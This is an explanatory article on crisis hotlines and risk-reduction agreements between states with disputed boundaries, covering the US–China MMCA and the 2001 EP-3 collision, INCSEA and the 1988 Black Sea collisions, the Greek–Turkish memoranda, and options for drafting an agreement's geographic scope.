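# Crisis hotlines and risk-reduction agreements between states that dispute a boundary, and their use for AI incidents

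## What crisis channels are and how a disputed boundary enters them

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement for two governments or militaries to contact each other about an incident. It may be a telephone line, a teleprinter circuit or a yearly meeting. Diplomats class these channels as confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct easier for a rival to understand without limiting its forces by treaty. A risk-reduction agreement goes further and requires states to follow rules of conduct or notify each other, to prevent accidents and unintended escalation. Nuclear rivals, navies that meet at sea and neighbours with an unsettled border have all signed such arrangements. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents involving AI.

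Many signatories to these agreements disagree about where one state's rights end and the other's begin. They often leave that question out of the text, and it comes up again when there is an incident.

In January 1998 the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese naval fighter collided off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held the plane's crew of 24 for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service report *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), the Pentagon suggested on 5 April that the MMCA might give the two sides a basis for discussing the collision. China decided against using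 it, ruled out a meeting between the two militaries, and put its Foreign Ministry in charge of the talks.

China broke no promise by doing so. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Maritime Matters* (1998), the parties hold special meetings only "as mutually agreed". The agreement covers forces "operating in accordance with international law" and does not specify any area of sea. The United States held that the EP-3 was in international airspace, which made the collision the kind of event the agreement was meant for. China's Foreign Ministry held that the plane had threatened China's security while flying over its exclusive economic zone. On that view, China could argue that the flight was not the lawful activity the agreement describes. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* lists surveillance in that zone and the right of entry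 in distress among the topics the two militaries later discussed through the channel.

### The main forms

A hotline is a channel for direct, rapid contact between named offices or leaders. The model for hotlines between leaders is the link between Washington and Moscow, which was set up because messages had travelled too slowly in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) records that a messenger brought the Soviet leader's letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Translating, transmitting and delivering it then took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. On 28 October, Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast "even though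 the official text has not yet reached me", as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

PNND, a network of parliamentarians for nuclear disarmament, dates the first drafts of a direct link to 1954 and treats the Cuban crisis as the final push. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva on 20 June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a link "for use in time of emergency". Each promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. According to the negotiating history kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States thought both sides should reserve the link for military crises moving too fast for ordinary consultation. The memorandum did not define "emergency" or limit the link to a geographic area, so either leader could use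 it about anything, anywhere. Such a link quickly reaches someone with authority, but a head of government may well not know what happened at sea an hour ago.

A military telephone line connects defence ministries or commands, which have more direct knowledge of events. The United States and China have one, the Defense Telephone Link, and Japan and China opened theirs in March 2023. In USIP's *Japan-China Crisis Communications Are Improving but Face Challenges*, Yasuhiro Kawakami, a retired Japanese rear admiral, notes that the Japan–China line connects the two defence ministers, one of whom is a politician. He would prefer it to connect the top uniformed officers, who know the situation at the front.

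Regular meetings are slow and suit work that can't be done during a crisis, such as reviewing past encounters or agreeing on how ships should talk by radio. MMCA delegations meet for two or three days on an agenda that both sides must accept, and they keep the details private. Either side can also refuse to attend. Beijing suspended these talks and other exchanges over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and The Washington Times (2024) described the working group's April 2024 session as the first since December 2021. The group met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

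A notification duty requires a party to tell the other in advance about events such as exercises or missile tests. It prevents surprise only if the notice contains enough information to act on. On 6 December 2025, aircraft from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* trained near Okinawa, and Japan accused them of directing radar at its fighters. China said, according to China Daily's *Beijing: Japanese fighter jets harassed pre-notified exercise zone*, that a Chinese warship had announced the flight training by radio and a Japanese warship had confirmed receipt. The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) agreed that its ship had received a short message, but objected that China gave neither the scale of the training nor the airspace and had issued no formal notice to aircraft or shipping.

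Rules of behaviour set out what crews should do when they meet, so they don't require a call. Under the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 navies approved in 2014, ships keep a safe speed and distance and follow common radio procedures. The South China Morning Post's *How China-Japan relations will benefit from new crisis management agreement* notes that the code specifies no geographic scope. The older model is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 (INCSEA), and Pedrozo (2012) lists several admirals and academics who have wanted a similar agreement with China.

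Governments often sign several of these arrangements together. The Japan–China Maritime and Aerial Communication Mechanism, in force since June 2018, combines yearly meetings, a hotline between ministers, and radio procedures for ships and aircraft. Each part needs its own trigger, the condition that obliges or invites a party to use it.

### Where an agreement applies

An agreement's geographic scope is where it applies. At sea, disputes over scope usually concern two zones in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign over this zone and the air above it, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. Foreign aircraft have no such right. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond the territorial sea and extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. There the state has sovereign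 rights over natural resources, such as fish and oil. States dispute whether it may also restrict foreign military activity.

A state declares an air defence identification zone on its own authority and asks aircraft inside it to identify themselves. The zone often extends far beyond the 12-mile limit, but it confers no sovereignty. Neighbours can declare overlapping zones, as China and Japan have over the East China Sea, so a pilot who ignores one state's instructions there may be following the other's.

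Boundary disputes differ in ways that matter when drafting an agreement. On land, the two sides may lack a common map. India and China disagree about where their Line of Actual Control runs, so a patrol can be on its own side according to one map and across the line according to the other, and a rule against crossing the line has two meanings. Disputes over uninhabited islets are about who owns the land, but ownership brings a territorial sea, so they also extend to the water and airspace for 12 nautical miles around. Japan controls the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea, for example, and China claims them as the Diaoyu.

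In the EEZ, by contrast, both governments may know where everyone was. In 2001 the United States put the collision about 70 miles off Hainan, and China put it at 104 kilometres, roughly 65 miles. They disagreed about what a foreign military plane may do there, which a better map would not have settled. The Congressional Research Service regards the law as clear that all aircraft may fly over the sea beyond the 12-mile limit, but President Jiang Zemin demanded an end to US reconnaissance flights along the coast. China's position was not entirely consistent. In its first statement, the Defence Ministry did not directly challenge the EP-3's right to be where the fighters met it, and complained only that the plane had violated Chinese airspace when it came in to land.

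### Which forces and events it covers

An agreement's substantive scope is the events, actors and equipment it covers. Two states can disagree about this scope even when they agree on their boundary.

The coastguard is the actor that crisis channels most often omit. Defence ministries sign for the forces they command, but much of the contact around disputed islets involves other ships. The Japan–China mechanism, for example, is between the two militaries and does not cover coastguard cutters. On the day it launched, the Japan Times (2018) reported that Chinese government vessels had entered the waters near the islets many times since 2012. Hatakeyama (2023) attributes the mechanism's limited effect partly to its exclusion of civilian institutions and its lack of binding force.

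Events are harder to sort, because one incident can have several parts. The EP-3 affair began as a collision, which is clearly a matter of safety at sea and in the air. Within half an hour it also involved an unapproved entry into Chinese airspace, followed by the detention of the crew and a dispute over whether China could board the aircraft. One suggested topic for meetings under the MMCA is "avoidance of accidents-at-sea". That topic fits the collision but poorly fits the later issues, which the two governments argued about for most of those 11 days.

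### What talk between rivals can and cannot do

Once the scope is settled and someone answers the telephone, whether the conversation helps depends on what each side has to gain from telling the truth. The standard treatment is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). It begins with the premise that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If instead each is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. In general, if one state puts its chance of winning at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*, no deal is possible at these costs once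 *p* + *r* exceeds 1.4.

Such optimism could come from private information, since each side knows things about its forces or its willingness to fight that the other does not. They do not simply share this information because each also wants a good bargain, and so has reason to exaggerate its resolve or hide a weakness. Fearon models a state A that decides how much to seize and a state B that may first announce what it would fight for. If B faces no penalty for what it announces, it will always make whichever announcement leads A to seize least. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Provided A does not choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some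 blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

A hotline call is cheap talk in this sense. Fearon allows that words are more credible when the speaker has something to lose, as when a leader would face political consequences at home for breaking a public pledge, or when the same parties deal with each other often enough to have a reputation to protect. The effect of reputation is some argument for regular meetings. A confidential call doesn't carry the domestic risk of a public pledge, because the public doesn't hear it.

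His model, however, concerns bargaining under threat of war, which differs from an accident that neither side wants to escalate. After an accident, the danger is that one side misreads what happened, and both sides gain from correcting the mistake. But a government would also say "it was an accident" after a deliberate ramming, so the useful messages are mostly those the other side can check, such as where the aircraft was, whether the crew is alive, and whether the remaining fighters have gone home. The 2001 collision fits this pattern fairly well. When US officials reached Chinese officials afterward, they learned that the crew was safe, but talking did nothing to settle the cause. China maintained that the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter, while the United States maintained that the EP-3 had been flying straight and level on autopilot. Some American commentators suspected that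 the Chinese military had misled its own leaders, in which case Beijing might have been passing on a false account in good faith.

Communication helps least when a state is applying pressure deliberately. The United States formally protested to China about dangerous interceptions on 28 December 2000, but they continued. On 24 January 2001, the fighter that later hit the EP-3 came within about 20 feet of another US plane. Chinese leaders may not have ordered those passes, but The Diplomat (2017) describes a continuing Chinese effort to interrupt or discourage US surveillance flights by "airborne brinksmanship". A clearer telephone line would not remove the motive for that effort.

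A state may not want clarity. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* reports that Kurt Campbell, a former US assistant secretary of state, argued in 2014 that Washington wants to prevent crises whereas Beijing wants to limit US operations. He also argued that China deters others by keeping them uncertain. On that view, the less the US military understands about Chinese forces, the better for China. This is an American official's reading of Chinese motives and deserves some caution, but it fits Fearon's point that a state can have good reasons to keep its rival uncertain.

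### Why governments sign without agreeing on the boundary

Japan and China took eleven years to set up their mechanism. Their leaders agreed to develop one in April 2007, and officials had a general framework by June 2012. Talks stopped that September, when Japan nationalised the Senkakus. International Crisis Group (2016) attributes China's return to the talks largely to dangerously close encounters between military aircraft. These encounters gave both governments a practical reason to want the mechanism.

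China and Japan were delayed by a disagreement over what area their hotline agreement should cover. Japan wanted to exclude the territorial sea and airspace around the disputed islands because it feared China would read their inclusion as "a legitimate right to approach them", The Diplomat (2017) reported, citing the Kyodo news agency. China wanted the islands included, according to the South China Morning Post's *How a long-awaited hotline could pave the way for calmer China-Japan relations*. The National Institute for South China Sea Studies, a Chinese research body, also calls the applicable sea area the main obstacle. The final agreement did not specify an area.

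The silence suited both governments, because Japan could maintain that it had granted no right of approach, and China that it had recognised no Japanese waters. Both got a telephone line and radio procedures for the open sea, where much of the danger lay and neither had a claim to protect. Either can suspend or end the arrangement by written notice, much as either party to the MMCA can leave at three months' notice. A government that expects the dispute to last for decades can reasonably accept an arrangement that reduces accidents now and leaves its claim unchanged.

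The decision not to name an area creates a problem near the islands. Hatakeyama treats the territorial waters there as excluded from the mechanism, although the two governments agreed only to leave the area unnamed. If a Chinese and a Japanese warship collide within 12 miles of the islands, officials in Tokyo will have to decide quickly whether using the hotline concedes something.

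## Writing an agreement's scope when the boundary is disputed

A drafter has to state which encounters the rules cover without stating who owns the place where they happen. A hypothetical case helps compare ways to do this. Two warships meet 8 nautical miles from an uninhabited islet. State A holds the islet and claims a 12-mile territorial sea around it, but state B denies that A has any territorial sea there. If the islet is tiny and far from other land, the disputed circle covers about 452 square nautical miles, roughly the area of Greater London. A ship at 16 knots takes an hour and a half to cross it.

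### Silence and reserved rights

Leaving geography out of the agreement, as the MMCA and the Japan–China mechanism do, is the easiest way to get signatures, but it lets the two states disagree about whether the agreement covers an encounter at the islet. A can argue that B's warship is an intruder and that the agreement protects only lawful operations, while B can argue that its ship was on the open sea.

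Drafters often add a without-prejudice clause, under which nothing in the agreement changes either party's legal claim. The United States and the Soviet Union put one in their 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which deals with forces operating near each other. Under Article VIII, the agreement "shall not affect" the parties' rights of navigation and overflight under international law. An attached statement adds that warships keep their right of innocent passage. The two states had disagreed about what those rights were, so Aceves (1993), in *Diplomacy at Sea*, concludes that the clause seems to have excluded disputes about passage from the agreement.

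A clause that reserves rights lets each party decide what its rights are. At the islet, B would claim a right to sail there and A a right to remove it, and each could say the agreement left that right untouched. Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty would be a better model for an incident channel. It says that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to territory. With similar wording, A's captain could answer B's radio call, and A's defence ministry could pick up the telephone, without conceding anything in law, though B's newspapers might still present the call as a concession.

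### The "high seas" formula and INCSEA

The most widely copied solution is to limit the rules to waters that no state owns, as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) does. The United States proposed talks in April 1968, after a series of incidents with Soviet ships and aircraft in the Sea of Japan, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

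The original title of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet incidents at sea agreement refers to incidents "On and Over the High Seas". At the time, that meant all waters beyond the territorial sea. The 1982 law of the sea convention then created the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which let states argue that the high seas begin only 200 miles out. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, cites the amended agreement under a title that refers to "Waters Outside the Limits of the Territorial Sea". That wording removes the doubt about the EEZ, but the agreement's scope still depends on the two sides agreeing where a territorial sea exists and how wide it is.

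Defining the scope was not a great obstacle for most pairs of states. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including Greece and Turkey, that signed agreements with Moscow on incidents outside territorial waters. Russia and Japan used the same limit in 1993, although they dispute the southern Kuril Islands and therefore the waters around them.

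INCSEA's duties are mostly about seamanship. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), ships must remain "well clear" of each other to avoid collision, and must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they may not launch objects toward those ships or light up their bridges. They must also leave room for ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

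Aircraft must keep a safe distance from ships and from each other. The Navy's instruction also prohibits deliberate interference with communications and lasers that could injure crews or damage equipment. According to the instruction, the ordinary collision regulations, known as the Rules of the Road, don't fully account for surveillance, and no internationally recognised rules existed for encounters between aircraft and ships. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

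Crews also needed a way to tell each other what they were about to do. In 1974 the two navies adopted a short code of signals that ships send by flag, flashing light or radio. Each message starts with YV1, so the other ship knows to look it up in the US–Soviet table instead of the international one. Each side also gives notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

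At the first annual review, in May 1973, the parties added a protocol in which each promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. It requires no special conduct from those ships, though governments must inform them of the rules. Coverage of government ships was less even. The US Navy's instruction includes the Coast Guard among the American forces that must comply, but on the Russian side it lists only naval and naval auxiliary ships, not those of the border guard, which also confronted American warships.

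### The attaché channel, the annual review and the argument over distances

After an incident, the American ship sends Navy headquarters a report of positions, courses, speeds, ranges and any signals exchanged. Headquarters can discuss the event with the Russian naval attaché in Washington soon afterwards. Under the instruction, these conversations "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The US government makes any protest through diplomats. Keeping the two separate lets naval officers compare facts before either government has taken a public position. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the negotiators aimed to prevent a commander's misstep from looking like an act of war.

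A fuller written report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart and, ideally, narrated video. The instruction advises crews to film the ship's wake, which shows how the vessel has been turning, and to keep part of their own ship in the frame for perspective. American units that Russia accuses must report too. The two navies then go through the year's encounters at the annual review, using these files.

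The review has been less regular than its name suggests. The U.S. Naval Institute article by the historian Moss mentions breaks of several years, though the sides met in Newport in July 2017 and, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, had last met in Moscow in June 2016. The review also depends on how well incidents are reported. In the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), headquarters complained that commands were underreporting incidents, which weakened the American position at the consultations, and told them to report when in doubt. Evidently each side uses the review partly to win an argument, so an agreement modelled on INCSEA should include a standard for evidence from the start.

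Moscow wanted INCSEA to set fixed distances for encounters. The US Navy refused and wanted the Rules of the Road to govern conduct. According to Moss, the agreement became possible only because the Soviets gave way, on a promise that the sides could revisit the issue. Russian officials have kept raising it. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the text gave no "distance of approach".

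Moss thinks fixed distances may now make sense for aircraft. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots, and a captain in that position has to judge in seconds whether the pilot means to attack. Radar and satellite navigation also make distances much easier to measure than they were in 1972. The case for fixed distances is weaker around a disputed islet, because A could station a few vessels there and use the required distance around each one to keep B away from the islet. The phrase "well clear" is vaguer and harder to exploit.

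### The Black Sea collisions and the joint interpretation

INCSEA's geographic limit mattered most on 12 February 1988, when the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* entered the Soviet territorial sea off Crimea. They were sailing under the US Freedom of Navigation programme, which sends ships and aircraft where the United States rejects a coastal state's restrictions. Both governments accepted that the water was Soviet. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told senators that the operation tested innocent passage, the right to sail through a foreign territorial sea without harming the coastal state's peace or security. Soviet rules of 1983 allowed foreign warships to exercise that right only on routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, with none in the Black Sea.

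Aceves reproduces the ships' own reports. A Soviet frigate warned the *Caron* by radio that Soviet ships had orders to prevent a violation of territorial waters, by striking the American ship if necessary. The *Caron* answered that it was in innocent passage. At 10:02 a.m., 10.5 nautical miles from the coast, another frigate hit the *Caron*'s side and scraped off some paint. Within minutes the frigate *Bezzavetnyi* turned into the *Yorktown*, causing minor damage to its hull and two missile canisters. Both American ships kept going, and the *Caron* left Soviet waters at 11:50, about two hours after the first warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Bump 2 Navy Ships in Black Sea; U.S. Protests* reported that Pentagon officials could recall no earlier deliberate bumping during Black Sea operations.

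The *Caron* reported an "IncSea violation". INCSEA exists to prevent conduct like ramming, but the agreement did not apply inside the territorial sea. The two governments instead protested through each other's ambassadors and argued about passage. A wider scope probably would not have prevented the collisions. The CIA judged that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the challenge to the American ships, and the captains had already made their intentions clear by radio.

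Reports of intelligence collection weakened the American legal case. Under the 1982 convention, a ship is not in innocent passage if it collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence. Unnamed Pentagon officials said that collecting intelligence was one purpose of the operation, but the US government denied this. In *Innocent passage in the Black Sea?*, Rubin (1988), a former professor of international law at the US Naval War College, questioned the legal advice and the political sense behind the operation.

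The convention's wording had also contributed to the dispute. In the English text of Article 22, a coastal state may require ships to use set lanes "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation". The Russian text, translated back into English, allows this "in the event of necessity and with regard to the safety of navigation". The United States read safety as the only reason a state could require such lanes, but the Russian wording allowed other reasons, such as national security. A drafter who compares only the English versions of an agreement can miss a disagreement like this.

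The two governments had military officers negotiate the DMA agreement, while lawyers and diplomats dealt with innocent passage in law-of-the-sea talks that had already been running for about two years. On 23 September 1989 the foreign ministers signed the lawyers' text, which is in the Centre for International Law's *1989 USA-USSR Joint Statement on the Uniform Interpretation of Rules* (1989). Under it, all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage, for which "neither prior notification nor authorization is required". A coastal state may impose lanes where navigational safety requires them, and ships keep their right of passage where there are no lanes. A state that doubts whether a ship's passage is innocent must tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain or correct its conduct. If a warship breaks the rules and ignores a request to comply, the state may order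 it to leave.

The Soviet Union accepted the US legal position and brought its border rules into line with the convention. Five days after the signing, the State Department told its embassies that the United States had assured Moscow it had no reason or intention to conduct further innocent-passage challenges in the Soviet territorial sea. Aceves found no later incursions by US warships into Soviet waters in the Black Sea. He credits the 1988 operation with forcing serious talks, but his evidence is the State Department's own assessment, and the department had an interest in presenting the operation as a success.

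A joint interpretation like this would help even if the islet's ownership remained unsettled. If A and B both accepted that warships may pass through a territorial sea without permission, B's ship could lawfully sail past whether or not the water belonged to A. But the interpretation would not cover B's aircraft, or a ship that stopped to conduct an exercise.

### The Greek–Turkish memoranda

Greece and Turkey used the "high seas" formula even though they disagree about the boundary itself. Their foreign ministers, Karolos Papoulias and Mesut Yılmaz, signed a memorandum in Athens on 27 May 1988 and a set of guidelines in Istanbul on 8 September. In the memorandum, as the Turkish blog Dış Politikada Kriz Yönetimi (2011) reproduces it, both states promise to respect each other's sovereignty and rights to use "the high seas and international airspace of the Aegean". Neither government had to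 give anything up, because each could decide for itself where the high seas and international airspace began.

In the Aegean, Greece has a territorial sea of 6 nautical miles but claims national airspace out to 10, and Turkey recognises only 6. Greece therefore considers a Turkish aircraft 8 miles from a Greek island to be in Greek airspace, while Turkey considers it to be in international airspace. Both agree that a ship directly below it is on the high seas. The disputed ring of airspace around one small island covers about 201 square nautical miles. The two states also dispute the ownership of some islets, where the formula leaves the status of the surrounding water unresolved as well.

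Two duties in the guidelines could form the basis of a better rule, because neither depends on where the boundary lies. Pilots must show "utmost caution when in proximity of aircraft of the other party", and the governments must contact each other through diplomatic channels before they issue statements about alleged violations. However, the guidelines' full title limits them to accidents and incidents "on the High Seas and International Airspace", so Greece could argue that they do not apply 8 miles from its islands, where they would be most useful.

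Implementation has been poor. In July 1996, eight years after the signing, both countries agreed to hold no national exercises in the Aegean's high seas and international airspace from 1 July to 1 September. NATO's *Press Release (96)107* (1996) called this a "partial resumption" of the memorandum, which suggests that it had lapsed in practice. NATO (1998) then announced that both sides intended to implement the 1988 agreements fully. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Confidence Building Measures* (1998) gave Ankara's account of what the two countries had recognised in 1988. A statement by one party shows how it reads the text, but unlike the US–Soviet interpretation, it doesn't bind the other.

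The two governments returned to military confidence-building measures in November 2023. Defence officials meeting in Ankara discussed a safety distance between warships, the idea that the US Navy rejected in 1972, according to thetimes.gr's *Greece Turkey Agree Confidence-Building Measures in the Aegean*. In December, the Prime Minister of Greece's *Athens Declaration on Friendly Relations and Good-Neighbourliness* (2023) also provided for such measures, but by its own terms it is not a binding international agreement. The wording left the disputed places without agreed rules, but it does not fully explain 35 years of stops and starts, since relations were bad enough to stall a well-drafted agreement too.

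### Naming an area or naming the encounter

A drafter can avoid terms such as "high seas" by marking an area on a chart, with coordinates if necessary. The DMA agreement allowed the parties to designate "Special Caution Areas", where their forces had to stay in contact and take measures to prevent dangerous activities. Officers then know where the extra duties apply. But both governments have to agree on the area, and a state that denies that an islet is disputed will be reluctant to designate the area around it. The parties can also mark an area to exclude it, as Japan wanted to do around the Senkakus. Exclusion protects the claim, but the rules then don't apply in the water where the two sides are most likely to collide.

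The other approach is to make the duty depend on an encounter between forces. The United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990) sets out rules that apply when the two sides' forces operate near each other in peacetime. The agreement grew out of a proposal by Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, for a forum like INCSEA's that would cover land and territorial waters. Two of the four dangerous activities it identifies, harmful use of lasers and harmful interference with command networks, depend entirely on conduct. The other two, accidental entry into the other side's "national territory" and hampering its forces inside a Special Caution Area, still depend on place.

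Under a "high seas" clause, A would say that the rules do not apply at the islet, and B would say that they do. If B also claimed the islet, both governments would regard the water as territorial sea. They would then agree that the rules did not apply, and each would regard the other's ship as the intruder. Under an encounter-based trigger, the rules bind both captains in either case. They have to keep clear, signal their intentions and keep their guns pointed away, without having to know whose water it is.

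A may still object, because it would be promising to treat a trespasser as an ordinary passing ship. The agreement can partly answer this objection by stating that the rules limit how a ship may act and do not decide whether it may be there. It also needs to define "proximity", and radar range or visual contact would be enough. A workable clause for the islet might apply the rules whenever the two parties' ships or aircraft detect each other within a set range, wherever they are, and state that nothing done under the rules supports or weakens a claim. The range would determine only when captains must start signalling, so A could not use it to keep B's ships away. Such a clause would not stop a government that had ordered its ships to ram, as the Soviet Union apparently did in 1988.

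The table compares the options for two warships 8 miles from the islet, where A claims a territorial sea and B denies it.

| Option | Wording in use | What it gains | How it fails | Result at the islet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on geography | The MMCA and the Japan–China mechanism name no area | Quick signature, with both claims intact | Officials must settle the scope during an incident | A and B can each apply their own map |
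| Without-prejudice clause | The DMA agreement "shall not affect" navigation rights | Protection for legal positions | Each side can treat its own conduct as a reserved right | B claims a right to stay, and A a right to remove it |
| "High seas" formula | INCSEA; the Greek–Turkish memorandum | Clear rules in undisputed water | The rules stop where the territorial sea begins, which may be the point in dispute | B says the rules apply, and A says they do not |
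| Named or excluded area | "Special Caution Areas" in the DMA agreement | Certainty for crews | The parties must acknowledge the dispute, or leave its centre without rules | The rules apply only if the parties have included the circle |
| Encounter-based trigger | "When in proximity", in the Greek–Turkish guidelines | The same duties wherever forces meet | "Proximity" is vague, and A may not want duties toward a trespasser | The rules bind both ships |
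| Joint interpretation | The 1989 US–Soviet text on innocent passage | A settled legal question, with no change to the treaty | It leaves ownership open and gives aircraft no right to pass | B's ship may pass, but may not stop to exercise |

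## Sea and air agreements that the two sides read differently

The United States and China have tried two of these options. The MMCA of 1998 names no area, and the rules the two countries adopted in 2014 apply when their ships or aircraft meet. Under both, the United States has wanted to discuss how crews behave during an encounter, while China has wanted to discuss why American surveillance planes and ships come so close to its coast. China's arrangements with Japan and the Philippines have had related problems around disputed islands and reefs.

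### United States–China: the 1998 text and its two readings

The MMCA provides for meetings but no faster channel, such as a telephone line or a duty officer. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, an admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes defence and foreign ministry staff and officers with experience at sea. A party that can't attend only has to notify the other in writing. Article VIII leaves any disagreement about interpretation to "consultation between the Parties", which is circular when the disagreement is over whether to consult.

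The underlying legal disagreement is over whether China may forbid foreign surveillance in its EEZ. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out both positions. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer who advised the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, thinks China's position has no basis in law. China regards the surveillance as a hostile act. It argues that it may forbid such operations because the law of the sea convention reserves the seas for "peaceful purposes" and because they harm its security and its rights in the zone.

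The United States answers that the convention gives the coastal state control over resources, the marine environment and scientific research in its EEZ, and leaves the other freedoms of the high seas to everyone. The convention restricts intelligence collection only for ships in innocent passage through a territorial sea, and its drafters could have extended that restriction to the EEZ if they had wanted to. Pedrozo also cites Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that produced the convention. Koh conceded that the text is unclear about whether a country may carry out military activities in another's EEZ, but he recalled a general understanding that it could.

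That is good evidence for the American reading, though it also shows that the negotiators didn't put the point in writing. American practice hasn't been entirely consistent. ASIL's *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet* notes that the United States has at times claimed "defensive sea areas" beyond its own territorial sea, in war or a declared national emergency. China's claim to control is much larger because it applies in peacetime.

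### The 2001 collision

The EP-3 and the Chinese fighter collided at 9:07 on a Sunday morning. Joseph Prueher, then US ambassador in Beijing and a retired admiral, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that the Chinese Foreign Ministry was not taking the embassy's calls. At about nine that night, the ministry rang and asked to see him urgently. Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time, writes in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that US Pacific Command posted a statement on its website at three that afternoon. The statement called for the return of the plane and crew and, he complains, did not mention the missing Chinese pilot.

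US officials attributed the silence to the Chinese bureaucracy essentially closing on Sundays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001). Prueher thinks that Chinese officials wanted to agree on a position before speaking to anyone. Both explanations could be true. Local officials and military commanders on Hainan held the crew. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US defence attaché first saw the crew at around midnight on 3 April, more than two and a half days after they landed.

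The MMCA could not have shortened that wait. At most it could have produced a meeting some days later, and China did not want one. On 4 April Tang told Prueher that the United States must accept full responsibility and apologise before China would release the crew, and that it must immediately end surveillance along China's coast. He added that the incident was "not a technical matter" and that treating it as one was an error. The MMCA is a forum for technical matters, so agreeing to use it would have meant accepting the American description of the incident.

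Each government preferred to discuss the subject on which its case was stronger. A discussion among pilots would have been about how the two aircraft were flying, which favoured the United States. Prueher, a naval aviator, argued that a large, slow aircraft could hardly have rammed a more manoeuvrable fighter, and he says the Chinese side backed away from the point. The Congressional Research Service also concluded that the Chinese pilot had apparently misjudged a close pass. In a discussion about surveillance, China was the injured party and the United States would have had to answer years of Chinese protests.

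The Chinese reading partly explains the collision. Tang writes that from the second half of 2000 the flights had become more frequent and had come closer to China, despite protests through many channels, and that the collision therefore had "a certain necessity". More flights do make an accident more likely. But the flights became dangerous because Chinese fighters were passing within a few feet of the planes, and China could have stopped those passes without accepting that the flights were lawful.

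The two sides ended the crisis by dropping the question of fault. Prueher says they wasted two days on it. Kenneth Lieberthal, a former White House adviser on China who happened to be in Beijing, told him that China would never admit blame, and Secretary of State Colin Powell agreed to stop arguing about it. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that the wording of an American letter was nearly settled by 6 April, but it took five more days to persuade China that it would get nothing better.

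The letter is a small example of how the two governments draft their agreements. Prueher (2001), in *Ambassador Joseph W. Prueher's Letter to Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan*, wrote that Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot, and that it was still not fully clear what had happened. He also agreed to say sorry that the Chinese had not heard the crew's request to land. Tang had language experts work on the Chinese version, and they advised him that "sorry" between governments is an apology. He presented it as one, while the Americans maintained that they had expressed sorrow without admitting anything. The letter led to the crew's return, and the surveillance flights resumed almost at once.

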